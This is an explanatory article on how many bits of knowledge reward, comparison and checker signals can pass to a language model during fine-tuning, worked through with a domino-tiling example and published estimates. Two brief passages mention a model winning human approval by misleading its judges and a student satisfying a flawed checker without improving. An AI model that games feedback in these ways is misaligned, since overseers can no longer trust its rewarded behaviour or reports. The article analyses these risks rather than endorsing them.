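# How much knowledge a reward or preference signal can pass to a language model

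## Training on text, on comparisons and on rewards

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first train it to predict a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. They then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems. In this later training, the model can learn from text by reproducing good answers that a person or a stronger model wrote. It can also learn from judgments of its own answers, which a person, another model or a checking program only scores or compares.

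Dominoes can cover a 3-by-10 rectangle in 571 ways, and a strong model can derive this number in a solution of about 1,000 tokens. A weaker model tends to cut the rectangle into five 3-by-2 blocks, each of which dominoes can cover in three ways, and answer 3⁵, or 243. This leaves out the tilings in which a domino lies across a cut. If the weaker model trains on the full solution, the text includes the missing idea. If it instead makes two attempts and receives only a mark showing which was better, the mark contains nothing about dominoes or cuts. Training on such marks has still produced large gains in mathematics and programming. How much can a model learn from a mark, and where does the rest of the gain come from?

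The student is the model being trained, and the starting model is the student before that training. A teacher is a model whose written outputs or token probabilities the student trains on. A judge is a model or person that only scores or compares answers. An episode is one complete attempt by the student, from prompt to final answer.

The distinction matters for oversight, the work of supervising AI systems. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say that feedback training is appealing because people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can demonstrate it. Someone who would never have found the domino argument can still test it on a 3-by-4 board by drawing all eleven tilings. If such judgements can build abilities that the supervisor lacks, people could keep training systems that outperform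 them. But Casper and colleagues consider it a fundamental problem that people judge difficult work badly even with full information and plenty of time, and that a model can win approval by misleading them. Judging may also not save effort when the judge is a language model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that comparing two answers may take such a model more computation than writing one, because it has to read both.

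A second reason for developers to care is that they may want a student model to learn a teacher's mathematics without its mistakes and mannerisms. A student that copies the teacher's text trains on all of these. Having the teacher only judge the student's answers might avoid this, but it is far from clear that it would. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) warns that biases in preference data, such as a preference for longer answers, pass easily into the finished model.

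### Bits, coins and dice

We can measure how much a model can learn from a mark in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. More generally, an outcome of probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so rarer outcomes carry more, and rolling a six on a fair die carries about 2.58 bits.

Entropy is the average over all the outcomes:

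$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die 2.58 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because most flips turn out as expected.

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose a friend rolls a die in the next room and calls out only "odd" or "even". Before the call there are six possibilities and 2.58 bits of uncertainty. Afterwards there are three possibilities and 1.58 bits. The difference, 1 bit, is the mutual information between the roll and the call:

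$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

If the friend gets it wrong one time in ten, the figure drops to 0.53. If the friend instead sends a long letter about the weather, the figure drops to zero, although the letter has far more entropy than the call. Length is therefore a poor guide to how much a message reveals about the thing of interest, but a message can never reveal more than its own entropy.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

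$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Let $P$ be a loaded die that shows six half the time and each other face a tenth of the time, and let $Q$ be a fair die. The divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is 0.42 bits. This is the average extra surprise per roll for a gambler who believes the die is fair when it follows $P$. The divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is 0.35 bits, so the order matters. If $Q$ gives zero probability to something that happens under $P$, the divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is infinite. Training code normally uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.

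### Copying a teacher's text

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the plainest way to use the 1,000-token solution. Write $x$ for the problem, $y$ for the solution, $y_t$ for its token at position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that the student computes with its weights $\theta$. Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

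At each position, the student receives the problem and the solution so far, and training makes the teacher's next token more probable. The domino solution supplies 1,000 such corrections. The sum normally excludes the problem's tokens, so the student learns to answer problems rather than write them.

Minimising this loss also minimises the KL divergence of the student's distribution from that of the training text. The divergence equals the loss minus the entropy of the text, which does not depend on the student. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) show this for the first stage of training in *RLHF Deciphered*, and the same algebra applies here. They call the approach behaviourist because it reproduces good answers without defining what makes them good.

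A teacher can hand over more than its words. Before writing each token it computed a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, about 32,000 of them in the early Llama models from Meta. Suppose that, at the point where the domino solution turns to the awkward tilings, the teacher gave "However" a probability of 0.6, "But" 0.25 and "Some" 0.1. SFT passes on only the word that the teacher happened to write. Distillation on token probabilities passes on the whole spread, with $\pi_T$ for the teacher and $k$ running over the vocabulary:

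$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = -\sum_t\sum_k \pi_T(k \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log \pi_\theta(k \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The student learns to match the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next token at every position in the text. People use "distillation" loosely for both this method and training on text the teacher generated, since both train a student to reproduce a teacher's behaviour.

Both also share a weakness. During training the student always continues from the teacher's flawless text, but in use it continues from its own. A student that goes wrong at token 200 is then on ground that training never covered. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the solution ("on-policy" means trained on answers the student itself has just written). The teacher then supplies its probability for each token the student chose, and in a common version the training signal is the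 gap

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which is positive wherever the teacher would have been readier than the student to write that token. Lambert lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models that developers have trained with newer forms of distillation. On-policy distillation blurs the line between text and scores, because the teacher writes nothing, yet the student still receives a separate number for each of the 1,000 tokens.

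### Learning from comparisons

Without seeing the solution, the student makes two attempts at the domino problem, one ending in 571 and the other in 243. A judge then marks the first attempt as better, and this mark is a preference label.

The older way to use such labels goes through a reward model, a language model altered to output a single number, the reward, for a problem and an answer. Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward $r$ into a probability of winning the comparison:

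$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The reward model gives two answers with equal rewards the same chance of being preferred, and an answer whose reward is higher by 2 about an 88 per cent chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change them. Training raises the probability of the verdicts the judge gave. The reward model then replaces the individual labels and can score attempts that no judge has seen.

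The student then trains on those scores by policy gradient. It writes an attempt, the reward model scores it, and the weights move by

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_t A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The gradient term is the direction in which to change the weights to make the token $y_t$ more likely. The number $A$, the advantage, measures how much better than expected the attempt turned out. If $A$ is negative, the update makes the token less likely. In the simplest versions, every token of the episode gets the same $A$. If the attempt ending in 571 spent 300 tokens on an approach that led nowhere, training reinforces those tokens along with the key step. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much of the early work on chat models, trains an extra network to estimate a separate advantage for each token.

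Left alone, this process would chase the reward model's errors as eagerly as its insights. Developers therefore usually maximise the reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from it. The model being trained should score as highly as possible while staying close to how the starting model writes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text close to the kind it was trained on, and without a penalty the model being trained might end up giving only a single high-scoring answer.

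This objective has an exact solution, and its form matters for the whole subject:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal student is the starting model with its answers reweighted. Suppose the starting model answers 571 on one attempt in five and 243 on the rest, and the reward is 1 for 571 and 0 for 243. At $\beta = 0.5$ the ideal student answers 571 about 65 per cent of the time, and at $\beta = 0.1$ more than 99.9 per cent. An answer to which the starting model gives zero probability stays at zero under any reward. This is only a weak guide to practice, because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability, and actual training never quite reaches the ideal.

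Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same formula to do without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the reward through the student's own probabilities. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a problem, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss on the pair itself. Write $y_w$ for the better answer, $y_l$ for the worse, and $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the student's probability of an answer divided by the starting model's:

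$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\Big)\Big]$$

Training on a comparison pushes the student to make the better attempt more likely, and the worse one less likely, than under the starting model. The push is strongest on pairs that the student still ranks in the wrong order.

### Learning from checked answers

A short program can grade the domino problem without relying on a judge's opinion. It extracts the final number from the student's attempt, compares it with 571 and returns a reward of 1 or 0. A set of tests can do the same for programming tasks. The program doesn't check the reasoning, so an attempt that reaches 571 through two errors that cancel out still gets a reward of 1. The reward is also no more detailed for a long solution than for a short one.

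A bare 1 or 0 becomes more useful beside other attempts at the same problem. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops PPO's extra network and has the student answer each question many times, 64 in the original work. Each attempt's advantage is its reward $r_i$ minus the group's average reward $\bar r$, divided by the standard deviation $s$, a measure of how widely the group's rewards are spread:

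$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Suppose the student tries the domino problem eight times and gets it right twice. Its pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, is 0.25. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one attempt in eight succeeded, it would get +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the student learns nothing from the group. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. As in PPO, once a token's probability has moved a set distance in the favoured direction, moving it further on that batch does not improve GRPO's objective.

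The original method kept the KL penalty and scored attempts with a trained reward model. Many later projects have dropped the penalty, partly because they score attempts with a checker, which is harder to exploit than a reward model. For example, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, has a rule-based checker and no KL penalty.

*DeepSeekMath* writes SFT, DPO and GRPO as versions of a single update. For each token in some text, the update multiplies a coefficient by the gradient that makes that token more likely. In SFT, the text comes from a dataset and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, the student writes the text and the coefficient is the advantage. So when the student learns the domino problem from a checker, it trains entirely on its own words, and the coefficients are the only information that comes from outside.

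Preference training can give the student outside text as well as outside labels. In the standard recipe for DPO, the starting model writes both answers and only the label comes from outside. The loss doesn't require this, and Sharma and colleagues paired one answer from the teacher with one from the student. If the teacher's domino solution wins such a comparison, DPO raises the probability of the teacher's own tokens, so the missing idea about dominoes across the cut reaches the student as text.

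## How many bits a reward or comparison can carry

When a student model writes every answer itself and a judge only marks them, the student can learn what the judge knows only through the marks. The total information it gains from the judge therefore cannot exceed the sum of the marks' entropies. This limit holds for every training method and model size, but real training sometimes breaks the assumptions behind it.

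### Deriving the limit

$S$ is whatever the judge knows and the student doesn't. In the domino problem, the judge is a checking program and $S$ is a single entry in an answer key, 571. For a human judge, $S$ could be years of experience. In round $i$ of training, the student writes an answer $y_i$ and receives a label $\ell_i$. The history $h_i$ is all the answers and labels from earlier rounds. We assume the problems and the starting model are known and fixed.

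The student produces $y_i$ from its current weights and some random numbers. The weights depend on $S$ only through the history, and the random numbers don't depend on it at all. Anyone who already has the history therefore learns nothing more about $S$ by reading the answer:

$$I(y_i; S \mid h_i) = 0$$

The label does depend on $S$, but it cannot reveal more than its own entropy:

$$I(\ell_i; S \mid h_i, y_i) \;\le\; H(\ell_i \mid h_i, y_i) \;\le\; H(\ell_i)$$

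Adding up the rounds gives the most that the complete record of answers and labels can reveal about $S$. Training computes the final weights $\theta_n$ from that record. According to the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, no computation on a message can increase what the message reveals about its source. So

$$I(\theta_n; S) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(\ell_i)$$

A thousand pass/fail rewards carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, whether the student has a million weights or a trillion.

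*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, derives the same limit for a single policy-gradient update. The update is the advantage multiplied by a gradient that depends only on the episode the student wrote, so the reward affects the update only through the advantage. The information the update gets from the reward is therefore at most the entropy of the advantage, which is at most $\log_2 B$ bits if the advantage can take $B$ different values. *STRIDE* (2026), which proposes training on written feedback, applies this to a reward of 1 or 0 and gets a limit of one bit. It adds that solutions with different mistakes all receive the same 0, so the reward doesn't show where a solution went wrong or why.

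Rewards also cannot pass on more information than the judge has. If the domino answer could be any three-digit number, its entry in the answer key holds 9.8 bits. Once 571 has passed, further rewards on this problem add no information about the key, even if the student needs many more of them before it answers 571 reliably.

### Why a long gradient doesn't carry more

A policy-gradient update contains one number for each weight the training can change, possibly billions in all. Nearly all the information in those numbers comes from the student, and a pass-or-fail reward adds only a single bit. Suppose the student has written an attempt at the domino problem and the checker hasn't run yet. A program with access to the student's weights and the attempt could already compute both possible updates, one for a pass and one for a failure, so the reward only determines which one is applied.

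Eight pass/fail attempts at a problem have $2^8 = 256$ possible sets of rewards. Under GRPO, an all-pass group and an all-fail group both produce no update, so there are at most 255 different outcomes, or just under 8 bits. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, give the general count as $k \cdot H(R)$ bits for $k$ attempts, which is at most $k$ bits for a pass/fail reward $R$. Without rewards, a student could still improve by treating its own most common answer as correct and training towards it, though this would draw only on what it already had. The paper's claim that the attempts contain no useful signal for getting better at the task without the rewards is therefore slightly too strong.

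For problems with one right answer, $k$ bits is too high a limit, because attempts that end in the same number get the same reward. If two of the eight attempts end in 571 and six in 243, then 571 is right, 243 is right, or neither is. With only three possibilities, the rewards carry at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. In general, the rewards for attempts with $M$ different final answers carry at most $\log_2(M+1)$ bits about the answer key, however many attempts there are.

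### What else can get in

The derivation holds only if every answer comes from the student alone, so it doesn't apply to a student that uses tools. For example, the student may search the web in the middle of an episode and find a page on domino tilings that contains the whole missing idea. Training code can leave the page's tokens out of the loss, but they still affect what the student writes next, and a reward at the end can reinforce what it writes. Error messages, files and replies from other people or programs can also bring in knowledge this way, and the entropy of the reward doesn't limit how much.

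Research on reinforcement learning (RL), the general term for learning from rewards, has long treated these observations as something to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) frames agent design around what information the agent should seek, how to seek it and what to retain. Thinking Machines points out that an algorithm that trained the student to predict its observations might extract far more from each episode, so the figure of one bit per episode may apply only to policy gradients.

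Outside text also enters when a preference pair includes a teacher's answer, as in the experiments by Sharma and colleagues. Less obviously, if a teacher picks each new problem based on the student's last mistake, the choice carries information about what the teacher knows, and one would have to count that information along with the labels.

### How the pass rate changes the count

A pass/fail reward carries its full bit only when a pass and a failure are equally likely. At pass rate $p$ its entropy is

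$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Seeing the right answer, if the student would have given it with probability $p$, carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. The two quantities move apart quickly as the pass rate falls:

| Pass rate | Bits in a pass/fail reward | Bits in seeing the right answer | Attempts per bit of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 0.08 | 6.6 | 12 |
| 1/100,000 | 0.00018 | 16.6 | 5,500 |

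At a pass rate of 1/100, a pass gives the student as much information as seeing the answer would, because the student has just written the correct answer. But 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure carries only 0.014 bits because it rules out one answer that was probably wrong.

A developer can't get around this limit by letting the student keep trying until it passes and then using the successful attempt as text for SFT. Demonstrations look so efficient because someone else has already done the searching, and here the student has to do it. Success takes 100 attempts on average, and the rewards for those attempts carry about 8 bits in total, slightly more than the 6.6 bits in the successful answer.

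Comparing $h(p)$ with $-\log_2 p$ is misleading at high pass rates. At a pass rate of 0.9, the reward has 0.47 bits and the right answer only 0.15, which wrongly suggests that a reward can reveal more than the answer itself. The two figures measure different things, since $h(p)$ is an average over passes and failures, while $-\log_2 p$ is the surprise of one particular answer. A fair comparison averages both. Suppose the student gives 243 a probability of 0.7, 571 a probability of 0.2 and some third number 0.1, and suppose these are also the real chances that each is right. Seeing the answer then carries 1.16 bits on average, and a reward for one guess sampled from these probabilities carries 0.81. On average, the reward never carries more than the answer, and the two are equal when there are only two possible answers, because ruling out one leaves the other.

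How bad this looks for rewards depends on how the graph's pass-rate axis is spaced. If pass rates are spaced evenly from 0 to 1, the reward's curve is a broad hump, above 0.7 bits for everything between 0.2 and 0.8. On a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes the same width, the hump is squeezed against the right-hand edge, and from 1/100,000 to 1/100 the reward carries almost nothing. The logarithmic axis is right if each tenfold rise takes about the same amount of computing. People sometimes borrow that assumption from scaling laws, which relate computing power to a model's loss, but those laws don't describe the pass rate. For a student that already passes most of the time, it may make more sense to space the axis by error rate, which gives the step from 90 to 99 per cent as much room as the step from 99 to 99.9. On any of these axes, a student that almost never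 succeeds gets almost no information from being marked.

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that three other measures of the training signal also peak at a pass rate of 50 per cent: the number of pass–fail pairs in a group, the overall size of the advantages, and the chance that a group contains both passes and failures. For a group of eight attempts, that chance is 99 per cent at a pass rate of 1/2, 8 per cent at 1/100, and less than one in ten thousand at 1/100,000, where nearly every group would be wasted.

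Zhu and colleagues then steered training towards a 50 per cent pass rate. When most of a group of eight attempts failed, the student tried again from partway through a successful attempt, and when most passed, it continued from partway through a failed one. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, a student with 14 billion weights reached the ordinary method's best score after 170 training steps instead of 300. In mathematics, with a student of 4 billion weights, helping only with the hard problems made training 1.13 times as fast, and also handicapping the student on the easy ones made it 1.92 times as fast. The second gain is more informative because the entropy formula rates a pass rate of 7/8 as poorly as one of 1/8, though many people would expect a student to learn best from problems it mostly solves. The method also changes which parts of a problem the student practises,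 so the speed-up supports 50 per cent as a target but doesn't measure how many bits the student absorbed. Zhu and colleagues don't claim that 50 per cent is the best difficulty for a whole course of training.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) analyzes the gradient instead of the reward's entropy. When rewards are 0 or 1 and no group average is subtracted, the signal-to-noise ratio of one episode's gradient is at most $\sqrt{p}$ in any direction, where $p$ is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 1/100, the ratio is at most 0.1. Averaging over $n$ episodes improves it by roughly $\sqrt{n}$, so the student needs on the order of $1/p$ episodes before the signal stands out from the noise.

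### Choosing, ranking and scoring

A preference label on two answers has two possible values and carries at most one bit. A judge who picks the best of $K$ answers has $K$ options, which makes at most $\log_2 K$ bits. Putting all $K$ in order allows $K!$ possible rankings (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $K$), or $\log_2 K!$ bits:

| Answers | Bits in picking the best | Bits in a full ranking |
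|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 3 | 15.3 |
| 16 | 4 | 44.3 |

These figures assume that every outcome is equally likely beforehand. If one answer is obviously the best, picking it carries close to nothing.

Picking the best answer from a long list yields little information for the number of answers the student has to write. The yield falls from half a bit per answer for a pair to a quarter of a bit for sixteen. Ranking all the answers yields nearly 2 bits per answer for eight and 2.8 for sixteen. Developers can split a ranking of eight into 28 pairs and train on each as a separate comparison, but the 28 labels together still hold only 15.3 bits, because many follow from the others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already implies that A beats C.

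A score from 1 to 10 can carry up to 3.3 bits, but carries less if the judge gives nearly everything a 7 or an 8. A reward is often stored as a 32-bit number, so it can carry at most 32 bits, though most of the digits in a score such as 0.7316482 are probably noise. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord doubts that a model could usefully extract more than a few bits from such a score, even where there is a good way to mark partial success.

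Noise can add to a label's entropy without adding knowledge. If a judge flips a coin to choose between two equally good answers, the label has one bit of entropy but carries no information about quality. If one answer is better and the judge picks it nine times in ten, the label carries 0.53 bits about which is better. If the judge picks it only three times in four, the label carries 0.19 bits. Casper and colleagues consider people's judgments of difficult work unreliable even under good conditions, so an estimate of one bit per comparison may be several times too high for such work.

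The bits are harder to count when a reward model gives the scores. Suppose people make 50,000 comparisons, developers fit a reward model to them, and the reward model then scores ten million attempts by the student. By the data-processing inequality, the scores can pass on at most 50,000 bits of what those people know, or about 6 kilobytes. The scores may well carry more than that in total, but the rest comes from the reward model itself, which had learned from a vast amount of text before it saw any comparisons. The same applies to a strong language model that acts as judge. Each of its labels can carry no more bits than the same label from a person, but the model draws on a great deal of knowledge to choose them.

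### Published estimates for whole training runs

Thinking Machines estimates that supervised learning provides $O(\text{number of tokens})$ bits per episode, while policy gradients provide $O(1)$. The information in text grows in proportion to its length, but the information in a reward stays the same however long the episode is. When episodes are thousands of tokens long, the model gets about 1/1,000 as much information per token from rewards as from text.

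The company trained a model on about 10,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards came to 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The company used this figure to explain why an adapter, a small set of trained numbers added to a fixed model, could hold everything the model could learn from the rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on rewards without first showing it worked solutions, went through 10,400 steps of 32 questions with 16 attempts each. That makes 5.3 million attempts and at most 5.3 million bits, about two-thirds of a megabyte. A trained language model can typically compress text to about 1 bit per token, so the rewards held at most about as many bits as a few dozen novels.

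A full bit per attempt is a deliberate overestimate. Each MATH problem has one right answer, so 32 attempts at a problem can carry at most $\log_2 33$ (about 5) bits about the answer key. The whole run then comes to about 50,000 bits instead of 320,000.

Ord counts information per token of computing and finds a much wider gap. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but some tokens are far more common than others, which lowers this to about 11. A model well into its first stage of training can already guess much of what comes next, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information.

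For rewards, Ord starts from the length of an episode. DeepSeek-R1, a later model in the same line as R1-Zero, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a hard mathematics competition in its first version and 23,000 in the next. With one bit at the end, that is less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that a model might write a million tokens before it learns whether it succeeded, or less than a millionth of a bit per token. He puts the reduction at a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. This range is compatible with the estimate from Thinking Machines, which assumed shorter episodes. Episodes have since grown longer, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes them as often hundreds of thousands of tokens long. It also notes that writing a token takes more computing resources than processing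 one that already exists.

The estimate of 3 bits per token of text is uncertain. Ord checks it against GPT-4, assuming a trillion weights of about 30 bits each and ten trillion tokens of training text. That gives 3 bits of storage per token, and he is a little surprised at how well it fits. But a weight holds less knowledge than the memory it takes up. Thinking Machines cites experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which networks stored about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, GPT-4 could have kept only 0.2 bits per token. This is still 2,000 times as much per token as a reward supplies at the end of a 10,000-token episode. The gap is large by either estimate, but its size depends a good deal on whether one counts the information in the text or only what a model can retain.

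### Whether the batch size sets the limit

Lu (2025), in *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning*, summarises Yingru Li's argument for a stronger-sounding claim, that an update with a single advantage per episode carries at most $\log_2 B$ bits, where the batch size $B$ is the number of episodes in one training step. For a batch of 64, the limit would be 6 bits.

This is false as a limit on the whole batch. A batch of two unrelated problems, with one attempt at each and a pass rate of 1/2 on both, has four equally likely sets of rewards. If the advantages are +½ for a pass and −½ for a failure, each set moves the weights differently, so the update carries 2 bits, while the formula gives a limit of 1. In the same way, 64 unrelated problems at a pass rate of 1/2 can supply 64 bits.

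Applied to each episode, the limit holds for pass/fail rewards only because they carry at most one bit whatever the batch size. It fails for finer scores. A score with 1,000 equally likely values carries almost 10 bits, whether the batch holds eight episodes or eight thousand.

The claim does hold if developers replace each score with its rank within the batch, since an advantage then has at most $B$ possible values. The confusion may come partly from the letter, because $B$ in the Thinking Machines derivation is the number of values the advantage can take. Lu also reports that separate advantages for each step of an episode would raise the limit to the entropy of the rewards, which is still one bit for a single pass or fail at the end. PPO's extra network can spread that bit unevenly over 1,000 tokens, which may help the student a good deal, but the network learned to do this from the student's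 own episodes and earlier rewards and has no other information about the judge.

### What the count leaves out

All these figures, including those for text, are upper limits. Thinking Machines stresses that how much a student absorbs depends on where it starts. If the starting model never earns a reward, the advantage is always zero and the student learns nothing, whatever the value of $\log_2 B$. For text, one bit per token is roughly what it takes to memorise a dataset word for word, and the company says this overestimates what a model needs in order to do better on new text. How much less it needs is an open question.

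A count of bits also doesn't distinguish useful bits from useless ones. Ord notes that success or failure at a task is nearly always relevant to that task, whereas much of the text on the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, has little value. He concedes that the argument from bits may therefore be much weaker than it first seems, but he still expects a gap of up to a millionfold to matter in practice, especially for the breadth of what models learn. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts the count and argues that the few bits in a reward are much better targeted.

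The limit also applies only to knowledge that comes from the judge. A student that tries laying a domino across the cut and arrives at 571 has found an idea that wasn't in the answer key. The reward only had to mark that idea as worth keeping, which took one bit. The same bit could just as easily reinforce something worthless. A checker that passed every attempt with an even number of words would supply about one bit per episode, and a student could learn to satisfy it without getting any better at counting dominoes.

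## What a student can recover through a narrow channel

Despite the limit on bits, for any teacher there is a reward function that would make the ideal student an exact copy of that teacher. The function gives each answer only a single number, and in practice the student is limited by how few of those numbers it receives in training.

### A complete reward function is a teacher

Take the usual objective, the reward minus a KL penalty, and give every answer the reward

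$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This is positive for answers that the teacher is likelier to give than the starting model, and negative for answers that it is less likely to give. The KL penalty is also an average over the student's own answers, so both terms fit under one expectation and the starting model cancels out:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T)$$

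A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the only optimal student is one that matches the teacher exactly. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) generalizes this result to any reward. The objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the student's KL divergence from the reweighted starting model, so it always has exactly one optimum.

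Suppose the starting model answers the domino problem with 571 on 20 per cent of attempts, the teacher does so on 95 per cent, and both answer 243 on the rest. With $\beta = 1$ and natural logarithms, the reward is 1.56 for 571 and −2.77 for 243. Multiplying the starting model's probabilities by the exponentials of these rewards gives the teacher's 95 and 5 per cent.

In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the same algebra to show that on-policy distillation is reinforcement learning with this reward and $\beta = 1$. They then multiply the reward by a factor. A factor of ½ would leave the domino student between the starting model and the teacher, at 69 per cent, and a factor of 2 would take it past the teacher, to 99.9 per cent. In mathematics and programming, they used a factor above 1 to merge several specialist teachers into their shared starting model, and the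 resulting student outperformed every teacher. *An RL View of OPD* (2026) adds that the teacher and the reference model must both give some probability to every token the student might write, because otherwise the logarithm is infinite or undefined.

Conversely, a complete reward function describes a teacher, even if nobody has built one. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be written as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some model $\pi$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

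None of this breaks the limit on bits, because a student receives only a tiny part of the whole function. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about $10^{4505}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and the function assigns a number to each. DeepSeek-R1-Zero received rewards for about 5.3 million texts. A student also receives rewards only for the answers it writes. If the teacher gives a particular worked solution a probability of $10^{-100}$ and the starting model gives it $10^{-300}$, the reward for that solution is about 460, but the student will never receive it because it will never write that solution.

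*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) shows that what a student recovers depends on which pairs of answers its training covers. If training matches the difference in reward for every pair of possible answers, the student reaches the true optimum. With few labels, it can end up favouring almost any answer. Suppose the only label on the domino problem says that 571 beats 243. DPO's loss approaches its minimum as the probability of 243 becomes vanishingly small relative to that of 571. A student that always answers 571 achieves this, but so does one that answers 600 in 999 of 1,000 attempts, 571 in the other, and never 243. Fisch and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which each answer has its own adjustable probability and appears in only one pair. In a real network the answers share weights, so the probability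 of 600 depends on how the network generalises.

Using a reward model doesn't add the missing information. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that training on a reward model's scores and training directly by DPO produce the same student if the optimisation is exact and the reward model and the student can represent the same set of reward functions. In practice, using a reward model often works better. The explanation they find best supported is that a rule for checking answers can be simpler than a rule for writing them, and so easier to learn from the same labels.

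### Unrelated facts and shared rules

How much a narrow channel limits the student depends on what the student has to learn. Suppose it must learn the founding years of 1,000 obscure villages, each equally likely to be any year from 1000 to 2023. Each village has 1,024 possible years, so specifying the right one takes 10 bits, and specifying all 1,000 takes 10,000 bits.

If a teacher supplies the years, the student needs to read 1,000 answers, one per village. If a checker only passes or fails each guess, a student that never repeats a guess needs about 512 attempts per village on average, or roughly half a million in total. A student that guesses at random and may repeat failed guesses needs about 1,024 per village on average, or roughly a million in total.

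A student learns far more from a judge that says which of two guesses is nearer. The student guesses 1511 and 1512, and the answer rules out half of the years. It then splits the remaining half in the same way, and after ten comparisons only one year is left. Each comparison provides one full bit, so 10,000 comparisons are enough for all the villages. This works only because years lie on a scale and the student chooses guesses that split the range evenly. If the question asked for the founder's name, there would be no halfway point, and a comparison would do little more than test two names at once. A language model that samples two answers in its usual way isn't doing a binary search either, because it doesn't choose them to split the range.

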